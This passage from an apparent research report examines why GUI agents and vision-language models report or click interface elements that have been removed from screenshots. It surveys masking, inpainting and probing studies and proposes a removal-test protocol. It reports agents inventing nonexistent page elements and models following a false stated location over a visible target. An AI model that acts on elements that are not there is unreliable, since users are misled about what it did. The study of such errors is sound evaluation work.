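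Even a perfect edit leaves the neighboring elements, which can show where the missing one belongs. If someone erased the 9 from a picture of a calculator, a person told to press 9 would press the gap between 8 and the edge. Similarly, if every row but one on a settings page has a switch at the right, the agent can use the other rows to locate the missing switch without remembering such pages. This is reasoning from the screen, which a small Δ is supposed to rule out. The missing Submit button differs from these cases if nothing else on the page is arranged in a row with it.

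### Screens that moved the target or disappeared

The zoom test helps separate these explanations because the target stays visible but moves to a new place. The two OS-Genesis agents barely changed where they clicked. OS-Genesis-8B put 95.6% of its clicks within 50 pixels of the old point and got 96.2% of the steps wrong. A patch, smear or gap can't account for that, so the best explanation for these two agents is a fixed tendency to click certain coordinates.

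The other nine moved nearly all their clicks. Aguvis is the most instructive. After editing, 97.2% of its clicks stayed where they were, but after zooming only 0.7% did, and it still passed 53% of the zoomed steps. It was therefore using the image, and the rest of the unzoomed page must have led it back to the old position. (Its masking results are puzzling. With 99.5% of its clicks within 50 pixels of a point that had been correct, a loss of 13.3 points is hard to explain.)

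Zooming is least informative for the elements of most interest here. Enlarging a quarter of the screen to full size doubles every distance from the screen corner in that quarter, so a target moves by exactly its original distance from that corner. A Submit button at (900, 950) on the 1000-point scale moves to (800, 900), a distance of 112 points. An agent that ignored the change and gave the old position would still pass, because the tolerance is 140 points.

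Cheng and colleagues also removed the whole screenshot. With neither an image nor an instruction for the step, UI-TARS-SFT still passed 15.1% of the time, more than twice the 6% expected from random clicks. However, targets on phone screens are not spread evenly, so a habit of clicking popular areas could also beat 6%. When the researchers restored the masked screenshot, the agent passed 53.8% of the time. The rest of the page therefore contributed far more than any expectation the agent had without an image.

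The researchers call this contribution "global visual memory". If it is memory, the agent may have a general layout prior, or it may recognize a particular app from training. The researchers think that high scores on AndroidControl and AITZ probably reflect exposure to similar screens during training, which makes app recognition plausible. But the 53.8% would also include cases where the 50-pixel block failed to cover the button or where its position could be inferred from neighboring elements.

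### Was the agent only following instructions?

Compliance is the other alternative to a layout prior as an explanation, since the instruction presupposes that the element exists. The same experiment with UI-TARS-SFT suggests that compliance is not the full explanation. The 53.8% came from steps without an instruction, so the agent often chose the hidden element's position when it had only the overall goal and the masked screenshot. The researchers report that adding the instruction made little difference. However, the agent passed 66.0% of the steps in the main masking test, where it had both the goal and the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat if the samples are comparable.

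A separate test measured how readily the agents follow an unsuitable instruction. On steps where the right action was to type text or open an app, the researchers replaced the instruction with "Click the Amazon APP" and left the overall goal unchanged. UI-TARS-SFT switched away from the right type of action in 70.4% of these steps, and Aguvis in 3.1%. Because Aguvis rarely followed the unsuitable instruction, instruction-following is a weak explanation for why it almost always clicked where an erased target had been. It is a better explanation for UI-TARS-SFT's behavior.

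Besides clicking, the agents could scroll, type, open an app, press Back, Home or Enter, wait, or declare the task complete. None of these actions lets an agent report that the target is missing, and none is obviously right when it is. Waiting makes sense if the page is still loading, and going back if the agent has reached the wrong screen. After either masking or editing, the agents waited, went back, went home or declared the task complete in about 5% of steps on average.

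AgentCPM-GUI and GUI-Owl did so most often, at 18.2% and 13.7% after masking. Cheng and colleagues credit reinforcement learning and the reasoning that these agents write out before acting. Written reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Aguvis also produces it but responded this way in 0.03% of the edited steps. The response is also not a reliable sign that the target is missing. AgentCPM-GUI chose one of these actions in 12.6% of steps with the target edited out and 13.7% of steps with the target in plain view on a zoomed screen. Only four of the eleven agents chose these actions more often with the target edited out than with the screen zoomed.

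The researchers' reflection score also leaves out some good responses. In one example, GUI-R1 noticed the black patch and tapped the search box instead. UI-TARS-1.5 opened the app's details page. Neither response counts toward the score because both are clicks.

The experiment shows that, for nine of the eleven agents, the rest of a page is often enough to trigger a click on a hidden target. It does not establish how many of those clicks came from a layout prior, because partly covered buttons and telltale gaps would also produce them.

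### Removing an object from a photograph

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary photographs. They used POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, designed to catch models that report absent objects. From a sample of 300 questions, they took the 149 whose correct answer was yes, such as whether a baseball glove is in a picture that has one.

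Software found the object in each picture and traced its outline. The researchers then made three versions. In the first, they blacked out only the object's pixels, and in the second, the whole rectangle around it. In the third, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one and left the rest of the scene unchanged. After they discarded failed edits and checked the others by hand, 117 pictures remained for the third version.

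The table shows how often each model said yes.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
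| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | |

The small drop for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 99% to 94%, is less alarming than it looks, because blacking out only the object's pixels leaves a silhouette. A black shape like a glove at the end of a player's arm is good evidence of a glove, and a person might well say the glove is there. Blacking out the rectangle around the object also removes the outline and the immediate surroundings, which is why it had more effect on every model. Even then, the object could be behind the rectangle, so "no" isn't clearly the right answer.

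When another object replaces the expected one, the right answer is clearly no, but the models still said yes in 27% to 63% of cases. With 117 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the differences among the Qwen models mean little, though all six rates are far above zero. Some of the yes answers may be confusion errors, in which the model mistook the new object for the old one.

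POPE also has ordinary questions about objects that were never in the picture. On unaltered photographs, with "unknown" as a third option, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly answered yes to 1% of those questions, compared with 34% after a replacement. For LLaVA, the rates were 4% and 63%. The formats differ slightly, but the gap is too large for that to be the main cause. A scene that used to contain a glove still has the player, the field and the ball, and it leads to far more false reports than a scene where a glove would be out of place. A checkout page without its Submit button similarly keeps the context that makes the button expected.

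A general habit of saying yes can't explain the answers either. When shown a completely black picture, six of the seven models almost never said yes, while Gemma did so for about a third of the objects. The scene itself caused the false reports, so they resemble the effect of a layout prior more than compliance with the question.

The token-removal experiment that prompted the study is a reason for caution in applying these numbers to screenshots. Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA on POPE fell by only about 3%. Photographs are redundant, and the vision encoder has already mixed information between neighboring patches by that stage. A small button may occupy a single token, and a model may still need that token even if it can lose most of the tokens in a photograph.

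### The yes/no margin

The models registered the missing object more strongly than their answers suggest. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, using a margin:

Δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

(This Δ has nothing to do with the accuracy loss in the screenshot study.) A positive margin means that the model favors yes. A margin of 2.20 means that yes is about nine times as probable as no, because *e*<sup>2.20</sup> ≈ 9. On the 149 questions whose original answer was yes, the averages were:

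| Picture | Average margin | Ratio of yes to no at that margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Object blacked out | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Rectangle blacked out | 1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 2.9 to 1 |
| All black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 |

Blacking out the object cut the ratio to about a tenth of its original value, but the average still favored yes. A model's answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. If the margin starts at 5 and falls by 3, the model still answers yes, and an experimenter who records only the answer sees no effect. Support for yes fell in 86% of cases, and in 62% it fell by more than 1.

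With the object replaced, the average margin was still more than one point higher than with the black picture. This difference is only a rough measure of how much the rest of the scene contributes, because the new object also affects the margin.

The researchers also used a request that didn't name the object, asking the models to list the most likely objects in the picture. They then ranked the original object's first token among all possible first tokens of the answer. Its median rank fell from 85 in the original pictures to 458 after the replacement. This suggests that an open request is less likely to bring up a missing object. The measure is crude, though, because it covers only the start of the list, and a model might mention the object third or fourth.

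### Offering "unknown" as an answer

A yes/no question forces the model to choose one answer or the other, so the researchers repeated some tests with "unknown" as an option. Most models rarely chose it. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, Gemma chose it most often, in 9% of cases, and four of the seven models never did. With the picture entirely black, only InternVL3 chose it, in 11% of cases. The others usually answered "no", which is reasonable for a black picture.

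Under heavy noise, Gemma chose "unknown" in 78% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 81%, compared with 16% or less for the other models. These two can decline to answer, but they did so when the picture was visibly corrupted, similar to how UI-TARS-1.5 responded to the black patch on a phone screen. Lan and colleagues offered the "unknown" option with unaltered pictures and with pictures degraded as a whole, but not with a single object removed. It remains unclear whether a model would choose it for an otherwise clean picture with one object blacked out, where it would be the most fitting answer.

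Both studies tested only open models, not proprietary frontier models. Their size comparisons don't support assuming that larger models would do better. Among the three Qwen3-VL models, the smallest answered yes least often after every change to the object, and the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter model when the object had been replaced.

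## What do the model's probabilities and internal states show?

A model can keep giving the same answer while its support for that answer falls, as the yes/no margins did when researchers blacked out objects in photographs. Probabilities and internal states may therefore provide information about a false report that isn't available from the answer alone. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this kind on web pages. It examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model from Alibaba, as it worked on live websites without screenshots.

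At each step, the prompt contained the task, a text summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. Each action had a type, such as "click", and a selector, which is a string that identifies an element in the page's code. The prompt also included an instruction, in capital letters, to use only actions from the list. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning and then its action. The researchers counted the action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list.

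Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. That figure would also include real selectors that the model copied incorrectly, so it is an upper limit on the share of fabricated elements. The most common pattern was invented elements such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find", which matched what the model was planning to do. In one case, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a search field that the list didn't contain, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

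The list was plain text, so a failure to see the page can't explain these errors. But the errors don't show whether the model expected a search field because most websites have one or because its plan needed one. Testing it on a task that doesn't require searching, on a site without a search field, would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also ran a removal test, in which they deleted the valid action the model had chosen and asked again. The model hallucinated in 38% of cases and otherwise chose another listed action. This is much lower than the share of phone agents' clicks that continued after the target was gone, but the text agent had a list of real alternatives and was explicitly told not to invent others. The 38% is also hard to interpret because the researchers describe deleting the action only from the list, so the page summary may still have shown the element,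 and they don't report how often the model asked for the deleted action again.

### A signal before the first word

A language model processes its input in layers, and this one has 28. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward networks process the numbers at each token separately.

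The logit lens, one way to read these numbers, converts the state at an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model was about to name an invented element, layers 21 to 27 converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". At layer 24 the word was often the Chinese for "search", followed by the English word. When the action was valid, the same layers converged on words from the page. The model seems to have represented the general concept of searching before it produced a name for the element.

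The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. They used 1,433 actions for training and 356 from other browsing episodes for testing. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. Given a random hallucinated action and a random valid one, this probe scores the hallucinated one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

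Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already committed to the hallucination. The probe might instead detect that the situation is difficult. For example, the prompt lists earlier steps with a verdict on each, and a model that has just failed may be more likely to fail again. It would be useful to compare the probe with a classifier given only such facts about the prompt.

### Changing the internal state

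If the probe has found something that causes hallucinations, changing it should change the output. The researchers turned the probe's weights *w* into a direction that points toward valid actions:

*v̂* = −(*w* / *σ*) / ‖*w* / *σ*‖

*σ* is the standard deviation of each number in the residual stream. Steering adds this direction to the model's state with a strength *α*. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions that became valid, followed by the percentage of valid actions that became hallucinated.

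| *α* | End of prompt, layer 18 | Start of selector, layer 17 | Start of selector, layer 17, new list format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 43.9 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |
| 20 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 41.9 / 2.3 |
| 40 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 58.1 / 7.0 |
| 60 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 48.8 / 30.2 | – |
| 80 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 96.9 | – |

Steering worked best at the start of the selector, after the model had written its reasoning, with 85.4% corrected and 7.0% broken. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the probe reached 0.80, corrected less than half as many, so the early signal is more useful for predicting the error than for preventing it.

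The sample was small. The percentages are consistent with 35 corrections among 41 hallucinated actions and 9 failures among 129 valid ones, so the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 72% to 93%. The reported rate also comes from the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so a new sample would probably give a lower one. An action counts as "corrected" if it is on the list, even if it does nothing for the task.

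Whether steering helps overall depends on how common hallucinations are. At the study's rate, 1,000 actions would include 326 hallucinations, and steering would leave about 95, half of them new. If only 50 in 1,000 were hallucinated, steering would raise the number to about 74.

The last column of the table shows results when the researchers replaced the JSON list with a numbered list of the same selectors. The correction rate at *α* = 40 fell from 85.4% to 58.1%, and the probe became much less accurate. The direction therefore reflects the format of the prompt as well as the hallucination, and a probe trained on one agent may not work on another that lists its actions differently.

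### Why the researchers found no small circuit

In some simpler tasks, researchers have traced a model's behavior to a circuit, a small set of components that produce it together. Aghzal and colleagues looked for a circuit for these hallucinations by multiplying the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and adding noise to each attention head. Most of these changes made little difference. The ones that caused errors often produced nonsense, such as a long string of zeros, whereas the model's own hallucinations were well-formed names like "Search make, model, or keyword".

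Combinations of components did little better. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Steering changes the whole state at one token, so it can succeed without showing which components produced that state.

The researchers also tried to find which part of the prompt was responsible when the model wrote "Search". Adding noise to the action list reduced the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, compared with about 0.68 when the noise was in the task description or at the start of the selector. The list therefore influenced the model even when the model's answer was not on it. Restoring the original state at layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the probability, but the model computes its answer directly from this last layer, so the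 recovery is weak evidence of where the decision arose.

The model's source of information also varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same selector value earlier and could recover it from its history when the list was corrupted. A circuit found in one step might therefore not explain the others.

These findings apply only partly to screenshots. They make it plausible that a VLM could name a missing button because its plan requires one, even if it has read the page correctly. They provide no evidence about position, because the text agent chose selectors instead of outputting coordinates. A VLM would also need its own probe and steering direction, since even a new list format weakened the existing ones.

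### Reading the probabilities of coordinates

For agents that output coordinates, the probabilities of the digits show where else they might have clicked. In "[0.71, 0.23]", the 7 places the click in one of ten vertical strips of the screen, so the probability of each digit in that position is the probability the model gives to the matching strip. Tao and colleagues examined the logits of these digits, the scores a model converts to probabilities. If the top digit is 6, they expect 5 and 7 to score higher than 1 or 9, because the strips for 5 and 7 are next to the strip for 6. They found that this pattern was often missing when a click landed near the wrong icon or near no icon.

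They summarize the logits in a Peak Sharpness Score (PSS). Let *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>9</sub> be the values for the ten digits and *m* the largest of them. The published formula averages the slopes on either side of the peak, but the values in between cancel out. For a peak at any digit from 1 to 8, it reduces to

PSS = *m* × (*m* − (*v*<sub>0</sub> + *v*<sub>9</sub>) / 2)

The score therefore doesn't take neighboring digits into account, even though they were the reason for introducing it. The reported averages are all below 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the logits, so the examples here use probabilities. If 6 has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is split between 5 and 7, the score is 0.36. It is also 0.36 if the rest is split between 2 and 8, although the probability is then spread over three separate parts of the screen.

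When the peak is at 0 or 9, a different formula applies:

PSS = (2/9) × *m* × |*v*<sub>9</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>|

A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.8, and none to 0 or 9, scores 0.64. If it instead gives 9 a probability of 0.8, and none to 0, it scores 0.14. A Submit button in the bottom right corner can therefore get a low score just because it is near the edge.

The table shows average scores on ScreenSpot, with standard deviations.

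| Model | Correct click | Near miss | Other wrong click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 ± 0.28 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.28 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 ± 0.33 | 0.54 ± 0.33 | 0.40 ± 0.31 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.43 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.24 |

For the two GUI models, clicks far from the target had lower scores on average, but the score ranges for near and far clicks overlap so much that a single score can't identify a wrong click. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the score is almost useless for detecting wrong clicks.

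Perplexity, a simpler measure, gave similar results on the test with scattered icons. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the tokens it wrote. Perplexity was 1.12 for correct clicks and 1.33 for clicks that weren't near any icon, which corresponds to average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.75. So the models were fairly confident even when they clicked where there was no icon.

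The target was on the screen in all of these tests. If it were missing, a model with a weak layout prior might produce flat probabilities, but one with a strong prior would produce a sharp peak at the button's usual position. A sharp peak therefore doesn't prove that the model has detected the target.

### Mapping other possible clicks

*BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model predicts a box's coordinates, the top-scoring digit is often so far ahead of the second that sampling repeated answers gives nearly the same box each time. To get alternatives, the method divides the screenshot into a grid, blanks out a random selection of cells and records the center of the box that the model predicts. After 300 rounds, these points form a map of where the model tends to place the target.

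They used these maps to sort 50 errors that the GUI agent TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro. In 27 cases, similar elements or misleading meanings distracted the model. In ten, it found the target but was slightly off, and in seven it failed to recognize the target. The remaining six fit no category.

The researchers call the first two groups "ambiguity bias" and "precision bias". Ambiguity bias is mostly what this report calls a confusion error, and precision bias is a small error in the coordinates, so neither term refers to a layout prior. The researchers attribute ambiguity bias to the way models write numbers. If the correct coordinate is 789, the answer 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 pixels away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is 12 pixels away. Training that scores each digit separately doesn't account for this difference. If wrong digits were the main cause, many of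 these errors should differ from the target by a single digit, but the researchers don't report checking that.

The maps could still help detect a layout prior. Some of the 300 rounds will have covered the target completely. If the predictions in those rounds still clustered at its location, the model would be placing the target without seeing it, guided by a layout prior or by the surrounding elements. The published analysis pools all the rounds, so it doesn't show these separately.

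BAMI handles ambiguity in a similar way, by blanking out the box that the model predicted and asking for another. Zhang and colleagues report that the next box then lands elsewhere, which is somewhat at odds with the phone experiments, where most agents kept clicking where the hidden target had been. The paper gives no figures for this, and the first box was often not the target. Desktop screens also offer many other elements to choose from.

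A second model then picks the best box. Its prompt includes an instruction to consider standard interface patterns, such as buttons for actions, so BAMI adds prior knowledge instead of removing it. That instruction and several related ones raised accuracy from 57.0% to 57.8%. The method cannot answer that none of the boxes is right.

### When the image contradicts what the model has read or learned

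Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at what happens inside VLMs when the image conflicts with other information, but only one, *Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses screenshots. Gong, Lu and colleagues turned ScreenSpot-Pro into 1,257 multiple-choice questions about which region of the screen contains the target. They then added a sentence claiming that an earlier view had shown the target in an incorrect region.

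This false claim turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 4.1% to 33.5% of all questions, depending on the model and the wording. An irrelevant sentence did so on at most 3.7%. When the false claim changed an answer, the model chose the region named in the claim in 69% to 99% of cases, even though the target was clearly visible elsewhere.

The researchers measured how the false claim changed the model's internal state by subtracting the state with an irrelevant sentence from the state with the claim. On new examples, 32 directions in the 4,096-dimensional state captured between half and two thirds of this difference. Removing part of the difference along 16 such directions restored the correct answer in 60 of 66 cases, while a random change of the same size restored it in seven.

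But the correction needs the model's internal state on the same question without the false claim, so it can't repair an answer without that comparison. The exact directions also mattered less than one might expect, since directions built from mismatched pairs of examples still restored 59 of 66 answers. More importantly, the "prior" in this study is a sentence in the prompt. The experiment shows how a stated location can override a screenshot, which is closer to compliance than to a learned expectation about where buttons go.

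Two studies that Gong and colleagues cite do examine learned knowledge, using pictures of objects and scenes. In both, the models usually answered from the image rather than from what they had learned. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues gave models pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models generally named the visible color when asked about the picture. Even when asked what color a strawberry usually is, they answered correctly only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because they often named the color in the picture.

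Answers from stored knowledge depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads. Switching off those heads changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers about usual colors to the visible color, but it changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible color.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used pictures of strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", the VLM LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across the dataset, the ordinary completion was still more probable than the one that matched the picture in about a quarter of cases. A few attention heads in the last layers favored either the ordinary completion or the one that matched the picture, and those that favored the picture gave it about twice as much attention as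 the others did.

These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that expectations make models report missing buttons, because the situations differ. A blue strawberry gives the model a competing answer, "blue". Blank space where a Submit button should be gives it no other coordinates to report, and if the prompt accepts only a point, the model can't answer that the button is missing. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found also supply knowledge when a question requires it. It isn't known whether they also do this when an element is missing and the question doesn't require that knowledge.

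A model can also detect something and fail to use it, a problem known as "seeing but not believing". *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes earlier work in which VLMs registered relevant visual cues internally but didn't fully use them in their answers. A VLM might similarly register that a button is absent and click anyway.

*Gaze Heads* (2026) comes closest to finding the mechanism a model uses to locate what it describes. It identifies attention heads, fewer than 9% of the total, whose attention shifts to whichever part of an image the model is describing. Redirecting them changes what the model describes. However, the study doesn't test where these heads attend when the model mentions something that isn't in the image.

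None of this work has located a layout prior inside a VLM. To do so, researchers would need to show the model a checkout page with no Submit button and find an internal signal that encodes where the button would usually be. The signal would also have to change when the page type or the requested element changes. Suppressing it should stop the false clicks without disrupting clicks on real Submit buttons, including those in unusual places.

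## How do you build a removal test?

To isolate a layout prior, a removal test needs screenshots that differ only in whether the expected element is there. The following protocol is designed to rule out other causes of a false report, such as a smear, a telltale gap or a second button that does the same job. It requires only screenshots and the model's answers, and it combines techniques from studies of screenshots, ordinary photographs and driving scenes.

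### Choosing the pages

The removed element must be one that nearly every page of the chosen type has. An experimenter can collect 50 live checkout forms, count how many have a Submit button, and keep the page type if at least 45 do. Alternatively, the experimenter can cover the lower half of a page and ask people which controls they expect there.

Using two page types with different expected elements helps. For example, half the pages could be forms with a Submit button and half could be video pages with a Play button. The experimenter asks about both buttons on every page, so each button is expected on one half of the pages and unexpected on the other. If a model tends to answer yes to the word "Submit", it will do so on both halves, so this tendency won't bias the comparison between expected and unexpected buttons.

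Saved web pages are convenient because they don't change between runs. *GUI-Perturbed* used archived pages from Mind2Web, a public collection of recorded web tasks, and rendered them with Playwright, a program that controls a browser. But *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released Mind2Web pages lack most of their original attributes, including the addresses that links lead to, so a tester can't always find out what a link or button does.

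Testers can avoid this problem by hosting the applications themselves. Yuan and colleagues used Gitea, a program for managing software projects, and an online shop built with Django Oscar, and loaded each with the same data every time. A tester can click everything on such pages, change their code and fill them with invented content that no model has seen.

The whole form should fit on the screen, with the footer in view and no scroll bar. Otherwise a model that reports a Submit button might be inferring that there is one further down the page. The tester should also keep pages on which the model misses the original button, to avoid the bias in the phone experiments, which used only the agents' successes.

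### Three ways to take the button out

Editing the page code gives the cleanest result. The style rule `visibility: hidden` hides the button but keeps its space, so everything else stays in place. The tester can then compare the screenshots from before and after the edit pixel by pixel, and any difference outside the button and its shadow means that something else changed. The rule `display: none` also removes the gap, but it changes the layout slightly because the following elements move up. Running both versions shows whether the gap affects the model's answers.

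Many desktop and phone screenshots come without editable code, but inpainting software can fill the button's area with a plausible background. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make 1,727 edited versions of 500 photographs. One program outlined each object, the researchers enlarged the outline slightly, and another program filled in the outlined area. People then sorted the results and repaired those with leftover shadows or fragments, since a leftover tail is enough to show that a cat was there. A leftover border or drop shadow can likewise reveal a removed button.

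The choice of software matters too. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares three removal programs on driving scenes. The highest-rated one was particularly good at removing shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still excluded pictures in which a clue remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's taillight.

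*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of scene pictures, warns that an inpainting model fills the space according to what it has learned and may alter other parts of the picture. The study's main finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different kind of inpainting model. On a checkout form, an inpainting model might paint a new button into the space. A person has to check for that, but the tester can undo other changes by copying back the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area.

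Covering the button with a solid patch is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. For driving scenes, *What Do They See?* (2026) chooses realistic inpainting over color fills and blurring, because a model may react to the strangeness of the picture instead of the missing object. Cheng and colleagues' black patches seem to have affected some phone agents this way. It is also unclear whether the button is still there behind the patch. The blacked-out rectangles in Lan and colleagues' photographs have the same problem, as does *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), which counts 177 photographs with a masked dog as pictures without a dog.

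| Method | What it can leave behind | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page code, space kept | An empty area the size of the button | Main test on web pages |
| Page code, space closed | Neighboring elements in slightly different places | Checking whether the gap matters |
| Inpainting | Smears, shadows, changes elsewhere or a newly painted button | Screenshots without editable code |
| Masking | A conspicuous patch that could hide a button | Comparison with older studies |

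### Checking that nothing equivalent remains

Removing one Submit button is not enough if the page has another. Yuan and colleagues measured how often web pages have two elements that do the same thing. Their software clicked roughly 1,000 points on each Gitea page and 700 on each shop page and recorded what every click did, while blocking changes to the server's data. On Gitea, 15.1% of working targets had a separate element with the same effect. In the shop, 27.5% did, often because a product's picture and title led to the same page. These figures cover all kinds of links and controls, so the share for Submit buttons may be much lower.

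The same technique can check an edited page. If any click still submits the form, the tester has to remove that element too or drop the page. Clicking won't reveal text that describes another way to submit the form, such as "Press Enter to pay", or text that implies there is a button, such as "By clicking Submit, you agree to our terms". The tester should remove such text from every version of the page, including the original, so that it can't explain a difference in results between them.

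Two people should then inspect each edited screenshot without knowing how the model answered. They look for a second button, an icon such as a paper plane or check mark, a keyboard hint, a border or a shadow. They also confirm that the unexpected element is absent, since a video page may well have a Submit button under its comment box. GUI-Perturbed kept a page only if all of its versions passed a manual review. The review checked, among other things, that the target had no duplicates and that its text and surroundings looked realistic.

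A second group can test for traces that the inspectors missed. They see an equal mix of edited pages and real pages that never had the button, and guess which were edited. If they are right much more than half the time, the edits are visible.

### The conditions

The table lists the conditions for a form. On video pages, Submit and Play swap roles.

| Screenshot | Button in the question | Correct answer | What it measures |
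| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Submit | Present | Whether the model can see the button |
| Submit removed | Submit | Absent | False reports of an expected element |
| Submit removed | Play | Absent | False reports of an unexpected element |
| Unrelated element removed | Submit | Present | Whether editing alone changes the answer |
| Submit moved | Submit | Present | Whether the model finds the button in an unusual place |
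| Submit moved, then removed | Submit | Absent | Where false clicks land |

The questions about Submit and Play use the same edited screenshot, so only the name differs. The prior effect is the false report rate for Submit minus the rate for Play. This difference still includes the effect of any gap or trace that suggests a Submit button, so the last two rows are needed.

The unrelated element might be a "Print" link of similar size, and the tester should remove it with the same method. If the model then stops reporting the Submit button, the edit itself has changed the model's answer. Moon and colleagues used this idea for a measure they call indecision, the share of answers about untouched objects that change after an edit.

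Questions about unexpected elements are easy to write because the screenshots need no editing. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) paired instructions with unrelated screenshots to produce more than 2.6 million training examples in which the target is absent. A test made only of such mismatches would probably underestimate the problem, because most of the screenshots would contain nothing to suggest that the target was there.

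### Moving the button before removing it

After an ordinary removal, the gap is also the place where Submit buttons usually sit, so a click there has two explanations. Moving the button first puts the gap somewhere else:

1. Mark the conventional place for the button on each page, using its position on the other forms. Do this before running the model.
2. Move the button to an unusual place, such as above the first field on the left. Close the old space so that it looks like ordinary background.
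3. Take a screenshot and check that the model can find the button there.
4. Hide the button but keep its new space, and take another screenshot.
5. Ask for a click and record whether it lands in the conventional place, in the gap or elsewhere. The first two areas should be the same size.

False clicks at the conventional place suggest the layout prior, while those at the gap suggest traces or context. If a Cancel button originally stood beside Submit, the tester should move both, because a Cancel button left behind would mark Submit's old position. The unusual place should also vary between pages, because a model that favors one point on the screen could otherwise appear to be finding the gap.

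The model could also tend to click the bottom right, where Submit buttons usually are, no matter which button it is asked to find. Asking about Play on the same screenshot checks for this. If the model also clicks the bottom right when looking for Play, its clicks there are not specific to Submit.

Clicks that land elsewhere may have hit a real element. *ConClick* uses software to identify the element under each wrong click and compares the number of hits with the number random clicks would produce. When two people reviewed 100 clicks that the software classified as hitting the wrong element, they agreed with 92. That is accurate enough for counting confusion errors, but a person should check any single click that matters.

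If the model makes many false reports when the gap is visible and few when the space is closed, the cue may be the rest of the page. *ReactBench* (2026) examines models' written reasoning about edited pictures and describes three cues that can lead them to report a removed object: a visible counterpart, an ongoing activity and the scene. On a form, these might be a lone Cancel button, half-filled fields and the title "Checkout". The tester can remove Cancel, empty the fields or change the title to see which cue matters.

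### Fixed wordings

The tester should write the questions before seeing any answers and change only the name of the button from one question to the next. These questions cover the three forms of the error.

| Question | Basic wording | Added option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | "List the buttons visible in this screenshot and say where each one is." | "If there are none, write 'none'." |
| Yes/no | "Is a Submit button visible in this screenshot? Answer yes or no." | "Answer yes, no or cannot tell." (replaces "Answer yes or no.") |
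| Click | "Give the coordinates of the Submit button as [x, y]." | "If no Submit button is visible, write 'not found'." |

Each question needs a new conversation, because a model that has just answered a question about Submit can no longer give an unprompted description of the page. The click question without a "not found" option shows where the model points when it has to choose a position. Only the version with that option lets the model reject the request, so comparing the two shows how much of the error could come from compliance.

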